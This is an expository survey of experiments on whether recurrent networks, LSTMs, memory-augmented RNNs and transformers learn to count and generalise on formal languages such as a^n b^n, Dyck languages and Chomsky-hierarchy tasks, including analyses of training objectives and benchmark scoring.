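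Another of Merrill's 2019 experiments complicates the ranking. Merrill trained networks with two hidden units to predict the next symbol in a^n b^n c, with n from 5 to 1,000, and tested them with n from 2,000 to 2,200. To predict the c, a network has to detect that the number of b's has reached the number of a's. The simple network, the GRU and the LSTM predicted every c correctly, and each had an overall accuracy of at least 99.9%. The simple network and the GRU had therefore counted to more than 2,000, although they are finite-state when saturated.

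Merrill attributes the contrast with Weiss and colleagues' GRU to the training objective, since predicting the next symbol gives a network much more feedback on a long string than accept/reject training does. The result also shows that saturation rules out some ways of counting that real networks can use, because a trained network can keep a count in small differences between values.

Those methods were fragile. When Merrill added a small amount of random noise to the networks' states at each step, the simple network's overall accuracy fell to 49.9% and the GRU's to 53.9%, but the LSTM's stayed at 99.9%. All three still predicted every c correctly, but the simple network and the GRU could have done so without counting. A network that always predicted a after a and c after b would also get every c right and score about 50% overall.

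## Why trained LSTMs stop counting too early

In 32-bit arithmetic, a single LSTM memory cell can count to 2^24, or about 16.8 million, but the LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on a^n b^n went wrong at about n = 256. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) compared two LSTMs of the same size on this language, one with weights set by hand and one trained. The hand-set network counts correctly and the trained one does not. Both have the same memory and update rule, so the difference must come from their weights.

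### A correct network with three units

Both networks predict the next symbol of a string that begins and ends with a special marker. A random process generates each string. At each step, it adds an a and a matching b with probability 0.7, and otherwise stops. After an a, the correct prediction is therefore another a with probability 0.7 and b with probability 0.3. After the first b, the string must continue with b's until it has as many b's as a's, and then the end marker follows.

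The hand-built network has three hidden units and follows the recipe of Weiss and colleagues. Its first two memory cells hold the constant 1, and its third adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. The output gate lets one cell through at a time, depending on the symbol just read. On aabb the network goes like this:

| Symbol read | Memory cells | Cell let through | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
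| Start marker | 1, 1, 0 | First | a 70%, end 30% |
| a | 1, 1, 1 | Second | a 70%, b 30% |
| a | 1, 1, 2 | Second | a 70%, b 30% |
| b | 1, 1, 1 | Third | b |
| b | 1, 1, 0 | Third | End |

After a b, the hidden vector contains the tanh of the number of unmatched a's, which is at least 0.76 until the numbers of a's and b's are equal, when it becomes 0. The whole hidden vector is 0 only then, and the output layer predicts the end marker.

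The weights that hold the gates open are 127, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the logistic function of 127 to exactly 1. The network predicted every n from 1 to 1,500 correctly. The network would be correct for every n if its counter stayed exact at any size.

### The best of 3,360 trained networks

Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the same shape in 3,360 configurations. They varied the number of training strings from 500 to 10,000, the starting weights, the penalties on large weights, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and early stopping (which ends training once the loss on held-out strings stops falling). They kept the network with the lowest loss on held-out strings. It had trained on 950 strings, in which n never exceeded 21.

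This network is right for every n up to 72. At n = 73 it starts to predict the end of the string one b too early. One of its cells clearly counts, but it does not reach the full count and drops slightly below 0 before the string ends. The network's probabilities at the start of a string are also slightly off, which Lan and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the short strings that dominate the training data.

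The training data contain almost no information about this error. Under the random process, about one string in 200 billion has n of 73 or more, since 0.7^73 is about 5 × 10^−12. Failing on all such strings therefore barely raises a network's average loss, even with unlimited training data.

### Scores that hide the failure

The trained network has a test accuracy of 77.3%, even though its errors start at n = 73 and the test runs to n = 1,500. This accuracy is the share of symbols predicted correctly, rather than the share of strings. It covers only the n predictions in each string that follow the first b, because only those are certain. On a long string, the network can predict most of the b's correctly before it predicts the end too soon. If it gets no string right beyond n = 72, it accepts only 72 of the 1,500 strings, or 4.8%.

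A network that always predicted b, without counting, would score 99.87% on this test. It would miss only the end marker in each string, for 1,500 errors in 1,125,750 predictions.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) introduces a benchmark for comparing architectures, in which the same problem appears. A network trains on 1,000/b strings and is tested on the next 1,000 × b strings in order of length. Its score is the largest b at which it passes. With a pass mark of 99.5% of the predictable symbols, an LSTM trained on 100 strings, with n up to 20, passed up to n = 10,020 and scored 10. With a pass mark of 100%, its score fell below 1, meaning it failed even when trained on 1,000 strings and tested on 1,000.

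Accept/reject tests have a similar weakness, which depends on how the experimenter chooses the strings outside the language. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, trained LSTMs on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them at lengths from 41 to 500. They did this with three kinds of wrong strings, and for comparison they also trained networks in which the recurrent weights kept their random starting values and only the output layer learned. These are the mean accuracies on a^n b^n c^n over ten runs:

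| Strings outside the language | All weights trained | Output layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Correct strings with up to a quarter of the symbols edited | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| Near misses, such as a^(n−1) b^(n+1) c^n | 74.4% | 74.5% |

An LSTM that has learned nothing about counting still gets 93.1% on random strings. On near misses, training the recurrent weights brought no gain on average, although the best trained run reached 87.5%, compared with 75.6% for the best run with random recurrent weights. Near misses do not measure counting directly either, since second-order networks, which Dave and colleagues say have no mechanism for counting, averaged 82.1% on them, better than the LSTMs.

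### Longer strings and other training data

The length at which an LSTM first fails depends heavily on how it was trained. In 2018 Suzgun and colleagues trained LSTMs on a^n b^n and on its counterparts with three and four different letters. After each pass through the training data, they tested each network on every string in order of length until it had made five errors. Of the four distributions of training lengths they tried, the uniform one gave the best results, and training on a wider range of lengths helped the networks handle longer strings. Networks trained mostly on long strings could still make errors on short ones. Adding hidden units made training faster and more stable but did not reliably increase the length the networks could handle.

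Ten networks trained on a^n b^n c^n, differing only in their starting weights, ended with similar losses but first failed at different lengths. A network with 36 hidden units, far more than a^n b^n requires, predicted the end of a^1000 b^1000 three symbols early, although several of its units were still counting up and down.

Dyck-1, the language of correctly nested brackets of one type, is a harder test because the count can rise and fall many times in a string. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, trained LSTMs with three units on 10,000 such strings of up to 50 symbols. On 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols, nine of ten networks made no mistakes and the tenth made one. The researchers concluded from this that LSTMs can count without limit. The LSTMs also did well on strings that interleave two or six Dyck-1 strings, such as ([)], where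 a network needs one counter for each bracket type.

The LSTMs failed on Dyck-2, where two types of bracket must nest correctly. The median LSTM predicted only 0.2% of the long strings correctly, and 35.8% of its own training strings. A shortage of bits does not explain this, because a string of 50 symbols never has more than 25 open brackets, which a machine can record in about 25 bits, and the networks' four memory cells have 128. But a network also needs weights that use its cells as a stack, and it is unclear whether such weights exist for a four-unit LSTM at that depth.

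*Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2022) repeated the Dyck-1 experiment with longer test strings. Its ten single-unit LSTMs were again almost perfect on strings of up to 100 symbols, but none of them got any of the 100 strings of 1,000 symbols right. The first error came after about 917 symbols on average.

To find out how the counting goes wrong, El-Naggar and colleagues tested the networks on a string of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. In most of the LSTMs, the count reached 0 shortly before the end, because each closing bracket lowered it by slightly more than an opening bracket had raised it. GRUs failed soon after the first closing brackets. Simple networks with ReLU units failed mostly at the last symbol, because the count was still above 0.

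In a subset of runs, training for 100 passes through the data gave no improvement over 30. Across 60 LSTMs from different stages of training, those with a lower loss on short strings tended to fail later, but the loss on held-out strings accounted for only about half of the variation in the first point of failure. Exact counting in an LSTM requires fully open gates, and in a brief check El-Naggar and colleagues found few networks with any.

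### Why rounding is not the cause

These failures happen too early for the limits of the number format to explain them. A 16-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2,048, and the 32-bit numbers that common software uses by default can do so up to 2^24.

| Trained LSTM | Longest training strings | First errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues, a^n b^n | n = 100 | About n = 256 |
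| Lan and colleagues, a^n b^n | n = 21 | n = 73 |
| El-Naggar and colleagues, Dyck-1 | 50 symbols | About symbol 917 of 1,000 |

The bracket strings need even smaller counts than their length suggests. In 1,000-symbol Dyck-1 strings from the same kind of generator, the highest count averaged 56.

Rounding errors appear too small to explain why the network stops counting so early, even if the counter's steps are not whole numbers and the errors add up. At n = 73, the network has made only 146 updates. In a cell that counts in steps of about 1, their rounding errors total roughly a thousandth of a step. The most direct evidence is that the hand-built network, which has the same three units, is still right at n = 1,500.

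Dave and colleagues say that precision contributes, because the output layer reads only the hidden vector, where tanh squeezes large counts together until they differ by less than the output layer can detect. In the networks they plotted, the counter also collapsed when a closing bracket arrived. But recognising a^n b^n only requires a network to tell 0 from every other count, and tanh is steepest at 0, so squeezing the large counts does no harm. The hand-built network squeezes them in the same way. The collapse must therefore come from the weights that training produced.

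### How exact the weights have to be

*Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) identifies exactly which weights make a network with one linear unit, which is simpler than an LSTM, count correctly. At each step the unit multiplies its old value by a weight *U*, then adds *a* for an opening bracket or *b* for a closing one. It should end at 0 exactly when the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in any order.

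A few short strings are enough to determine the weights:

1. The string must give 0, so b + Ua = 0.
2. The strings (()) and() must both give 0. Subtracting one equation from the other and simplifying leaves b − a = U(b − a), so either U = 1 or a = b.
3. If a = b, step 1 gives U = −1. The unbalanced string (( would then also give 0, which is wrong.

So U must be exactly 1 and b must be exactly −a. These values work at every length, because the unit then always holds the number of unmatched brackets multiplied by a. The networks El-Naggar and colleagues trained only came close to them. One group learned from two-symbol strings to predict whether opening brackets outnumbered closing ones. These networks reached 100% accuracy in training but only 69% on strings of 50 symbols. Training on eight-symbol strings raised accuracy at 50 symbols to 92.7% and brought the weights closer to the exact values.

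*Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* (El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a single ReLU unit, whose output cannot go below 0. The conditions are again U = 1 and b = −a, and a must be positive.

A tiny deviation of U from 1 can ruin a long count. Suppose U is 0.9995, with a = 1 and b = −1. After 500 opening brackets, the unit holds about 442 instead of 500. This value also shrinks during the countdown, so it reaches 0 after only about 400 closing brackets. On a string of ten symbols, the same network is off by about a hundredth of a step. An LSTM's forget gate multiplies the old cell value as U does, so a gate that is nearly but not fully open has the same effect.

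El-Naggar and colleagues then examined whether training could be expected to find these weights. They varied a and U in small steps around the correct values and measured the loss on short strings and the length at which the network first failed. The network worked on the longest strings with the correct weights, but for both of the usual loss functions the loss was lowest at other weights. Training also made networks that started with the correct weights less accurate. Before training, the network got every string of 1,000 symbols right. After 30 passes through the Dyck-1 data, ten such networks got an average of 1.2% right with one loss function and 2.9% with the other.

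### The lowest loss is not at the correct weights

Lan and colleagues give the same diagnosis for the LSTM. In their view, more data, more training steps or a wider search would not fix the failures, because the correct network does not minimise the usual training objectives.

The basic objective is cross-entropy, which adds up a penalty for every symbol, with larger penalties for symbols the network thought less probable. The network that minimises cross-entropy on a training set fits that sample, including its accidents. If the largest n in the sample is 21, for example, b always follows the twenty-first a. The correct network gives b a probability of only 30% there, so it has a higher cross-entropy on the sample than a network that gives b 100%, even though the second network is wrong about the language.

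Designers usually counter this overfitting with a penalty on the size of the weights. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares, and a coefficient sets the penalty's strength. But the hand-built LSTM needs large weights, because a logistic gate gets close to 1 only when its input is large. An input of 5 gives just 0.993. The hand-built network has 13 weights of size 127 and three of size 254, and the squares of these weights alone add up to about 403,000.

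Lan and colleagues calculated the loss on a grid of points around the hand-built network and around the best trained one. The table gives the lowest loss in each area and the test accuracy of the network at that point. The penalties have a coefficient of 0.1, the weakest setting they tried.

| Objective | Loss near hand-built network | Accuracy there | Loss near trained network | Accuracy there |
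|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 100% | 0.358 | 77.3% |
| With L1 penalty | 250 | 100% | 16.7 | 77.2% |
| With L2 penalty | 37,200 | 99.87% | 42.3 | 77.2% |
| Description length | 3,920 | 100% | 5,880 | 78.0% |

The two networks have nearly the same cross-entropy. The best network trained without early stopping or a penalty reached a cross-entropy of 0.357, slightly lower than the correct network's, but scored only 65.0% on the test. Adding either penalty gives the trained network a much lower loss than the correct one. The choice of 127 is partly arbitrary, because 20 would also open the gates in 32-bit arithmetic. Using 20 would cut the L2 loss to roughly 1,000, still more than 20 times the trained network's.

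Under the L2 penalty, some networks close to the hand-built one have a lower loss. The nearby network with the lowest loss has an accuracy of 99.87%, the same as a network that always predicts b. With stronger L1 penalties, the accuracy at the lowest-loss point falls to 96.2% and then to 0%.

### Penalising the length of the description

The last row of the table uses an objective based on the minimum description length principle, which Rissanen introduced in 1978. Suppose a sender transmits a network, then the training strings in a code based on the network's predictions, in which likely symbols take fewer bits. The best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. The length of the encoded strings is the cross-entropy in bits, and the length of the network's description replaces the L1 or L2 penalty.

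Lan and colleagues measure the first part by writing each weight as a fraction and counting the bits needed for its sign, numerator and denominator. The weight 127 takes 19 bits, but 126.537 takes 57, because it is written as 126,537/1,000. The bit count depends much less on a number's size than on how many digits it takes to specify. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.1, which is 1/10, and 0.02234, which is 1,117/50,000. The L1 and L2 penalties are lower for 0.02234 because it is smaller, but 0.1 has the shorter description length.

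This objective reverses the ranking of the two networks. The hand-built one needs 3,920 bits and the trained one 5,880. They fit the data almost equally well because strings with a large n are almost absent from it, so nearly all the difference comes from the objective's preference for simple weights. Of the objectives that Lan and colleagues compared, only this one has its lowest loss at a network with perfect accuracy.

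### Objections to the diagnosis

Lan and colleagues tested only one language, and they acknowledge that their search was local. An LSTM of this shape has 108 weights, and for each network they evaluated 2,601 points on a two-dimensional slice through the weight space. Perfect networks might have low L1 or L2 losses elsewhere in that space, and a faulty network might have a shorter description than the correct one.

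The slice is also an easy test for description length. Its directions are random, so a step away from the correct, hand-built network turns simple weights like 127 and 0 into long fractions, which lengthens the description almost everywhere. The hand-built network would probably have been the lowest point even if the objective were of little use for learning. The comparison with the trained network is more informative, although nothing in that network's training favoured short fractions.

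A larger problem is that gradient descent cannot use this objective. The number of bits jumps whenever a weight changes slightly, so there is no smooth slope to follow. In the benchmark study, Lan and colleagues used an evolutionary search instead of training an LSTM on the objective. The search changes networks at random and keeps those with the shortest total description. From 100 strings of a^n b^n, it produced a network with one hidden unit that was right up to n = 35,000, the largest value tested. The same method failed on Dyck-2 and on the versions of a^n b^n with three and four letters. Lan and colleagues suspect the search is at fault, because in earlier work it had missed networks with shorter descriptions that people could build by hand.

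The evolved network differs from an LSTM in architecture, search method and objective, so its success cannot be credited to the objective alone. To isolate the effect of the objective, Abudy and colleagues ran the same evolutionary search with four different objectives. They started each search from a correct network and checked whether the search kept it. The table gives the final network's loss on test strings, as a percentage above the best possible loss.

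| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| a^n b^n c^n | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Small fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

Minimising description length came closest to the optimum on every language, but it did not always preserve a correct network. On Dyck-2, the search shortened the network from 579 bits to 327, while the training strings took about 9 more bits to encode. This reduced the total description length but left the network slightly worse than the one the search started from. On the fragment of English, the final network assigned zero probability to a correct symbol.

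When the search could change the weights but not the structure, the differences on a^n b^n nearly disappeared, and all four objectives came within 0.2% of the optimum. Gradient descent that started from correct weights also moved away from them, with or without a penalty. The change was again small on a^n b^n, but on Dyck-1 the gap grew from 0.8% to 5.0% with L1 and to 4.4% with L2.

These percentages are a poor measure of how far the networks can count. Abudy and colleagues weight each test string by its probability, so a network that failed from n = 73 onwards would score almost as well as one that never failed. The bracket strings in their test have at most ten symbols.

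Older evidence also suggests that the objective is only part of the explanation. When Gers and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a Kalman filter, their LSTMs counted much further after training on the same short strings. A better search can therefore extend the range a long way without a new objective, though this does not refute Lan and colleagues, because counting further is not the same as counting exactly. Suzgun and colleagues found that the choice of training lengths also matters, and Lan and colleagues generated strings with a random process that makes long ones exceptionally rare.

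## Fifteen tasks across the Chomsky hierarchy

The evidence on a^n b^n covers one simple language and mostly one architecture. Delétang and colleagues asked more broadly whether the Chomsky hierarchy predicts which networks generalise to inputs longer than those they were trained on. They trained 20,910 models on fifteen tasks from three levels of the hierarchy, using inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reuses all fifteen tasks and the same training and test lengths.

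### Tasks in place of languages

Each task in this study requires the network to map an input string to an output string rather than accept or reject a string, so the experimenter does not have to choose strings outside a language. The network reads the input, then one blank symbol for each symbol of the answer, and outputs its answer at the blanks.

A task's level is the level of the machine that can compute the mapping, and it can differ from the level of the strings. In Reverse String, for example, the inputs and outputs both range over all strings of a's and b's. That set is regular, but no finite automaton can reverse strings of every length.

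One task from each level shows what the levels require:

- **Cycle Navigation (regular).** The input lists moves around a ring of five positions, where 0 means stay, 1 means forward and 2 means back. The answer is the final position, so 010211 gives 2. Five states are enough.
- **Reverse String (context-free).** The input aabba gives abbaa. A machine with a stack pushes every symbol it reads and then pops them all.
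- **Duplicate String (context-sensitive).** The input abaab gives abaababaab. The answer starts with the first symbol, which is at the bottom of a stack, and the machine has nowhere to keep the symbols it would have to pop to get there. A machine with a tape can go back to the start and read the string twice.

Delétang and colleagues trained each architecture from ten random starting points with three learning rates, and reported the best run. Each run lasted a million steps, with 128 newly generated strings per step. The score is the percentage of answer symbols that are correct, averaged over all the test lengths, and 90% counts as success. Guessing scores 50% on most tasks and 20% on those with five possible symbols.

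### A stack and a tape that gradient descent can train

Gradient descent works only if a small change in the parameters has a small effect, but a stack machine either pushes a symbol or does not. Joulin and Mikolov (2015) make this choice continuous in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*. At each step the network computes three weights that add up to 1, for pushing, popping and doing nothing. The new stack is the weighted average of the three stacks these operations would produce.

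Suppose the stack holds 0.8 above 0.2, with zeros below. The network gives a weight of 0.9 to pushing the value 0.5 and a weight of 0.1 to popping. The new top is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47, and the cell below it holds 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72. The network receives the top of the stack as an extra input at the next step.

The mixing blurs the contents more with each step. If a network gives pushing a weight of 0.99 at every step, only about 37% of the first symbol is still in the right place after 100 steps. Joulin and Mikolov reduced the problem by rounding the weights at test time, so that the network carried out one operation per step. They trained a stack network on a^n b^m c^(n+m) with fewer than 20 a's and b's and tested it up to 60. It got 43.3% of the lengths right without rounding and all of them right with rounding. The unrounded network had enough memory but did not control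 it precisely enough.

The Stack-RNN in the study by Delétang and colleagues is a simple recurrent network with 256 units and one such stack, in which each cell holds eight numbers. Their Tape-RNN replaces the stack with a tape. It follows the "Baby Neural Turing Machine" from *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019). That machine always reads and writes the first cell, and it shifts the contents of the memory instead of moving a head. For example, one operation turns [a, b, c, d, e] into [e, a, b, c, d]. Suzgun and colleagues report that networks with this kind of memory or a stack learned to recognise nested brackets of up to six types, whereas LSTMs had failed with two.

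The Tape-RNN has two built-in advantages over the Stack-RNN. It can jump left or right by exactly the length of the input, as well as write and move by one cell. It can also take extra steps between reading the input and giving the answer, up to twice the input's length. Both make tasks such as Duplicate String easier.

### The scores

The table gives the best scores on ten of the fifteen tasks.

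| Task | Level | Simple RNN | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | Regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| Parity | Regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Cycle Navigation | Regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.9 |
| Reverse String | Context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 |
| Arithmetic with brackets | Context-free | 41.3 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 |
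| Solve Equation | Context-free | 51.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 25.7 |
| Duplicate String | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Binary Addition | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 54.3 |
| Binary Multiplication | Context-sensitive | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Bucket Sort | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

The hierarchy predicts that the simple RNN will solve only the regular tasks, that the Stack-RNN will also solve the context-free ones, and that the Tape-RNN will solve all fifteen. Of the 45 results for these three architectures, 40 fit the prediction. In the other five, a network failed at a task that its type of memory should allow, so none of the three solved a task above its level.

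### How the trained networks used their memory

Delétang and colleagues looked inside some of the successful networks. On parity, the simple RNN's hidden vectors formed four clusters, one for each combination of the running answer and the last symbol. An automaton needs only two states for parity, and Delétang and colleagues suggest that the network also tracked the parity of the other letter. A simpler explanation is that the network stored the last symbol along with the state, as Korsky and Berwick's hand-built parity network does. The Stack-RNN never pushed anything onto its stack while computing parity, so it also worked as a finite automaton.

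On Reverse String, the Stack-RNN pushed at every step until the first blank and then popped until the end, as a pushdown automaton would. When the training strings had fewer than about ten symbols, it didn't learn this and failed on longer strings, probably because it had memorised the answers. On arithmetic with brackets, it pushed its running result at each opening bracket, left the stack alone during the calculation, and popped the stored result at the closing bracket.

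The Tape-RNN's solution to Duplicate String is less conventional. In the example that Delétang and colleagues plotted, the input is aaba and the network proceeds as follows:

1. It writes the string to the tape, moving one cell at a time.
2. In a single step, it mixes jumping right with staying in place, which puts a second copy of the string on the tape.
3. It jumps back to the start and waits.
4. At the first blank, it begins reading out both copies.

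The second step works because the memory is a weighted average of the string in its original position and the string shifted by the length of the input. This puts two copies side by side, each at reduced strength. An ordinary tape machine would have to copy the string symbol by symbol. The network's solution works at every tested length, but it relies on this averaging and on a jump whose distance the designers chose, so it isn't evidence that training found the method a linear bounded automaton would use.

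### Results that do not fit the hierarchy

Bucket Sort involves sorting the digits of a string, so 421302214 becomes 011222344. The task is context-sensitive, but a machine needs only five counters to solve it, one for each digit from 0 to 4. LSTMs can use their memory cells as counters, which explains their score of 99.3. Counter languages do not correspond to any one level of the hierarchy, so we cannot tell from a task's level whether counting is enough to solve it.

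The Stack-RNN scored 78.1 on the same task by mixing push and no-op actions, which let it keep several counts in one stack. The Tape-RNN scored only 70.7, although in principle it could solve the task easily.

The transformer solved Bucket Sort but failed on parity, a much easier task for an automaton. Delétang and colleagues relate this to input order. Attention combines information from the whole input without regard to position, unless position signals are added to the symbols. Bucket Sort does not depend on order, and Even Pairs, the other task the transformer solved, only requires comparing the first symbol with the last. But parity does not depend on order either, so order cannot be the whole explanation.

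The transformer's score of 61.9 on Cycle Navigation may partly reflect how it represents the moves. In one trained network, the first layer computed the proportion of each type of move in the input instead of the count. One extra forward move changes that proportion by five percentage points at length 20 but by only 0.2 at length 500. The five possible answers formed clear clusters for short inputs but overlapped for long ones. Position signals also cause a problem, because on long strings they take values that did not occur in training.

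Solve Equation requires solving for x, modulo 5, in an equation such as −(x − 2) · (4 − 3 · (−2)) = 0. The Stack-RNN scored 56.2, although the task is at its level of the hierarchy. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to the need for a nondeterministic controller, which can follow several possibilities at once. But a deterministic machine can also solve the task by calculating the result for all five values of x in parallel and storing five results at each bracket instead of one. There are at most 5^5 = 3,125 combinations of five results, so a finite set of stack symbols is enough. The failure looks like a training problem, though the extra work per step may also be too much for a single layer.

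No architecture came close to solving the Binary Multiplication or square root tasks. Delétang and colleagues point out that multiplication takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the input's length, while these networks take a number proportional to the length itself. Memory of the right kind therefore does not help, and the Chomsky hierarchy does not capture this limit because it classifies problems by memory rather than time.

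### How much the design decides

The theorem about finite automata cannot explain most of the failures. Reversing a binary string of 500 symbols takes 500 bits of memory, and the simple RNN's 256 units hold 8,192 bits in 32-bit arithmetic. The LSTM has twice as much memory and scored slightly lower. The hand-built stacks described earlier store at most one bit per unit and would run out of memory well before length 500, so a solution would have to store more bits in each unit. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that their training found no weights that solve the failed tasks, but that they cannot rule out that such weights exist.

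The study therefore measures something closer to a preference in learning. All the architectures came close to the best possible performance at the training lengths, but only those with a stack learned a rule that also worked on longer strings.

Reporting only the best run, chosen by its test score, hides how rarely training succeeds:

| Architecture and task | Best run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN, parity | 100.0 | 95.5 |
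| Stack-RNN, Reverse String | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| Stack-RNN, arithmetic with brackets | 96.1 | 75.8 |
| Tape-RNN, Duplicate String | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Tape-RNN, Binary Addition | 100.0 | 74.3 |
| LSTM, Bucket Sort | 99.3 | 79.4 |
| Transformer, Bucket Sort | 91.9 | 35.7 |

The best Tape-RNN solved four of the seven context-sensitive tasks, and the average Tape-RNN solved only one. A simple RNN's score is the best of 30 runs per task, a transformer's the best of 150 and a Tape-RNN's the best of 180, because the transformer and Tape-RNN had more settings to vary. Some of the Tape-RNN's lead may come from the extra runs, though the simple RNN's scores on context-sensitive tasks are so close to chance that more runs would probably not have closed the gap.

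In a second experiment, Delétang and colleagues had the networks write each answer one symbol at a time and read back what they had written, as language models do. The recurrent networks scored much as before. The transformer, which could no longer look ahead in this version, rose from 52.8 to 100.0 on Duplicate String and fell from 91.9 to 40.4 on Bucket Sort. Delétang and colleagues conclude that the answer format does not change an architecture's place in the hierarchy. But the format changed which context-sensitive task the transformer could solve, so the transformer's place is hard to determine.

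They also tested whether larger models and longer training would help, using transformers with 5 to 25 layers trained for 100,000 to 10 million steps. On parity, the score stayed between 49.9 and 52.0. They describe this as a hard limit on what scaling can achieve. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because all the additional training strings had at most 40 symbols, and more strings of those lengths do not determine how a network should handle longer ones.

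### Training networks to accept and reject

Butoi and colleagues object that the Chomsky hierarchy classifies languages, so experiments on mappings between strings provide evidence about a different and less well understood hierarchy. Their benchmark, FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition), turns most of the fifteen tasks into languages. For example, a string belongs to the Bucket Sort language if it consists of some digits, a marker and the same digits sorted, as in 45134#13445. The benchmark has 18 languages, including one of brackets nested at most three deep.

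Butoi and colleagues trained each network on a fixed set of 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, half of them outside the language, and tested it on 5,010 strings of up to 500 symbols. They used validation strings to decide when to stop training and which version of a network to keep. To measure what an architecture tends to learn, they used validation strings of up to 40 symbols, which give no information about how to treat longer strings, and averaged the accuracy of ten runs. To measure what it can learn, they used validation strings of up to 80 symbols and took the best of 40 runs. The table gives both accuracies, with the average first. Guessing scores about 0.5.

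| Language | Level | Transformer | Simple RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | Regular | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.00 |
| Parity | Regular | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Cycle Navigation | Regular | 0.84 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.93 |
| Majority (more 1s than 0s) | Context-free | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| Marked Reversal, as in 001#100 | Context-free | 0.64 / 0.87 | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.95 |
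| Marked Copy, as in 001#001 | Context-sensitive | 0.63 / 0.86 | 0.76 / 0.95 | 0.69 / 0.95 |
| Bucket Sort | Context-sensitive | 0.63 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.96 | 0.69 / 0.83 |

The main result agrees with that of Delétang and colleagues. The networks reached perfect accuracy only on regular languages and on Majority, which a machine with one counter can recognise, and the transformer again failed on parity. FLaRe did not include networks with a stack or a tape, so it does not test the claim that external memory lets a network recognise languages higher in the hierarchy.

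The FLaRe results differ from the earlier study's on several tasks. On Even Pairs, the transformer was the most reliable of the three architectures in FLaRe and the least reliable in the earlier study. On Bucket Sort, the LSTM scored almost perfectly in the earlier study but lowest of the three in FLaRe. The simple RNN and the LSTM solved Cycle Navigation perfectly in the earlier study, but all three networks scored only 0.93 in FLaRe. They failed on strings that had the right format and the wrong final position. Butoi and colleagues suggest that having to check the format as well makes the language harder, and neither larger networks nor more training data removed the problem. The language is regular and needs only a small automaton, so its level in the hierarchy did not predict this failure.

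The scores of 0.95 on Marked Reversal and Marked Copy are less impressive than they look. By a rough calculation, a network could score above 90% by checking only for a single # in the exact middle, without comparing the two halves. This is because a random string rarely has a single # there, and most of the edits that make a correct string wrong move the # away from the middle or add a second one. In the Binary Addition errors that Butoi and colleagues examined, the simple RNN and the LSTM went wrong only on strings with the right format and the wrong sum, which suggests a similar shortcut.

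### Differences within one level

Language models also score lower on tasks from higher levels, according to *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026). If a language's level were the main influence on how easily a network learns it, languages at the same level should be about equally hard to learn. van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *MLRegTest*, tested this for the lowest level with 1,800 regular languages from 16 subclasses. The smallest automaton for each language has between 2 and 613 states, with a median of 11.

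In experiments with simple RNNs, LSTMs, GRUs and transformers, performance depended significantly on the subclass of regular language. The size of the smallest automaton for a language was a poor predictor of performance. All the architectures had trouble with periodic languages, such as parity, which require a machine to count in cycles. They generally did better when membership depended on adjacent symbols, as in "contains aa", than when it depended on symbols far apart.

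The test strings also made a large difference. Van der Poel and colleagues built pairs of strings that differ by a single edit, one inside the language and one outside it. The networks did worse on these pairs than on random strings. Dave and colleagues' LSTMs likewise did worse on near misses.

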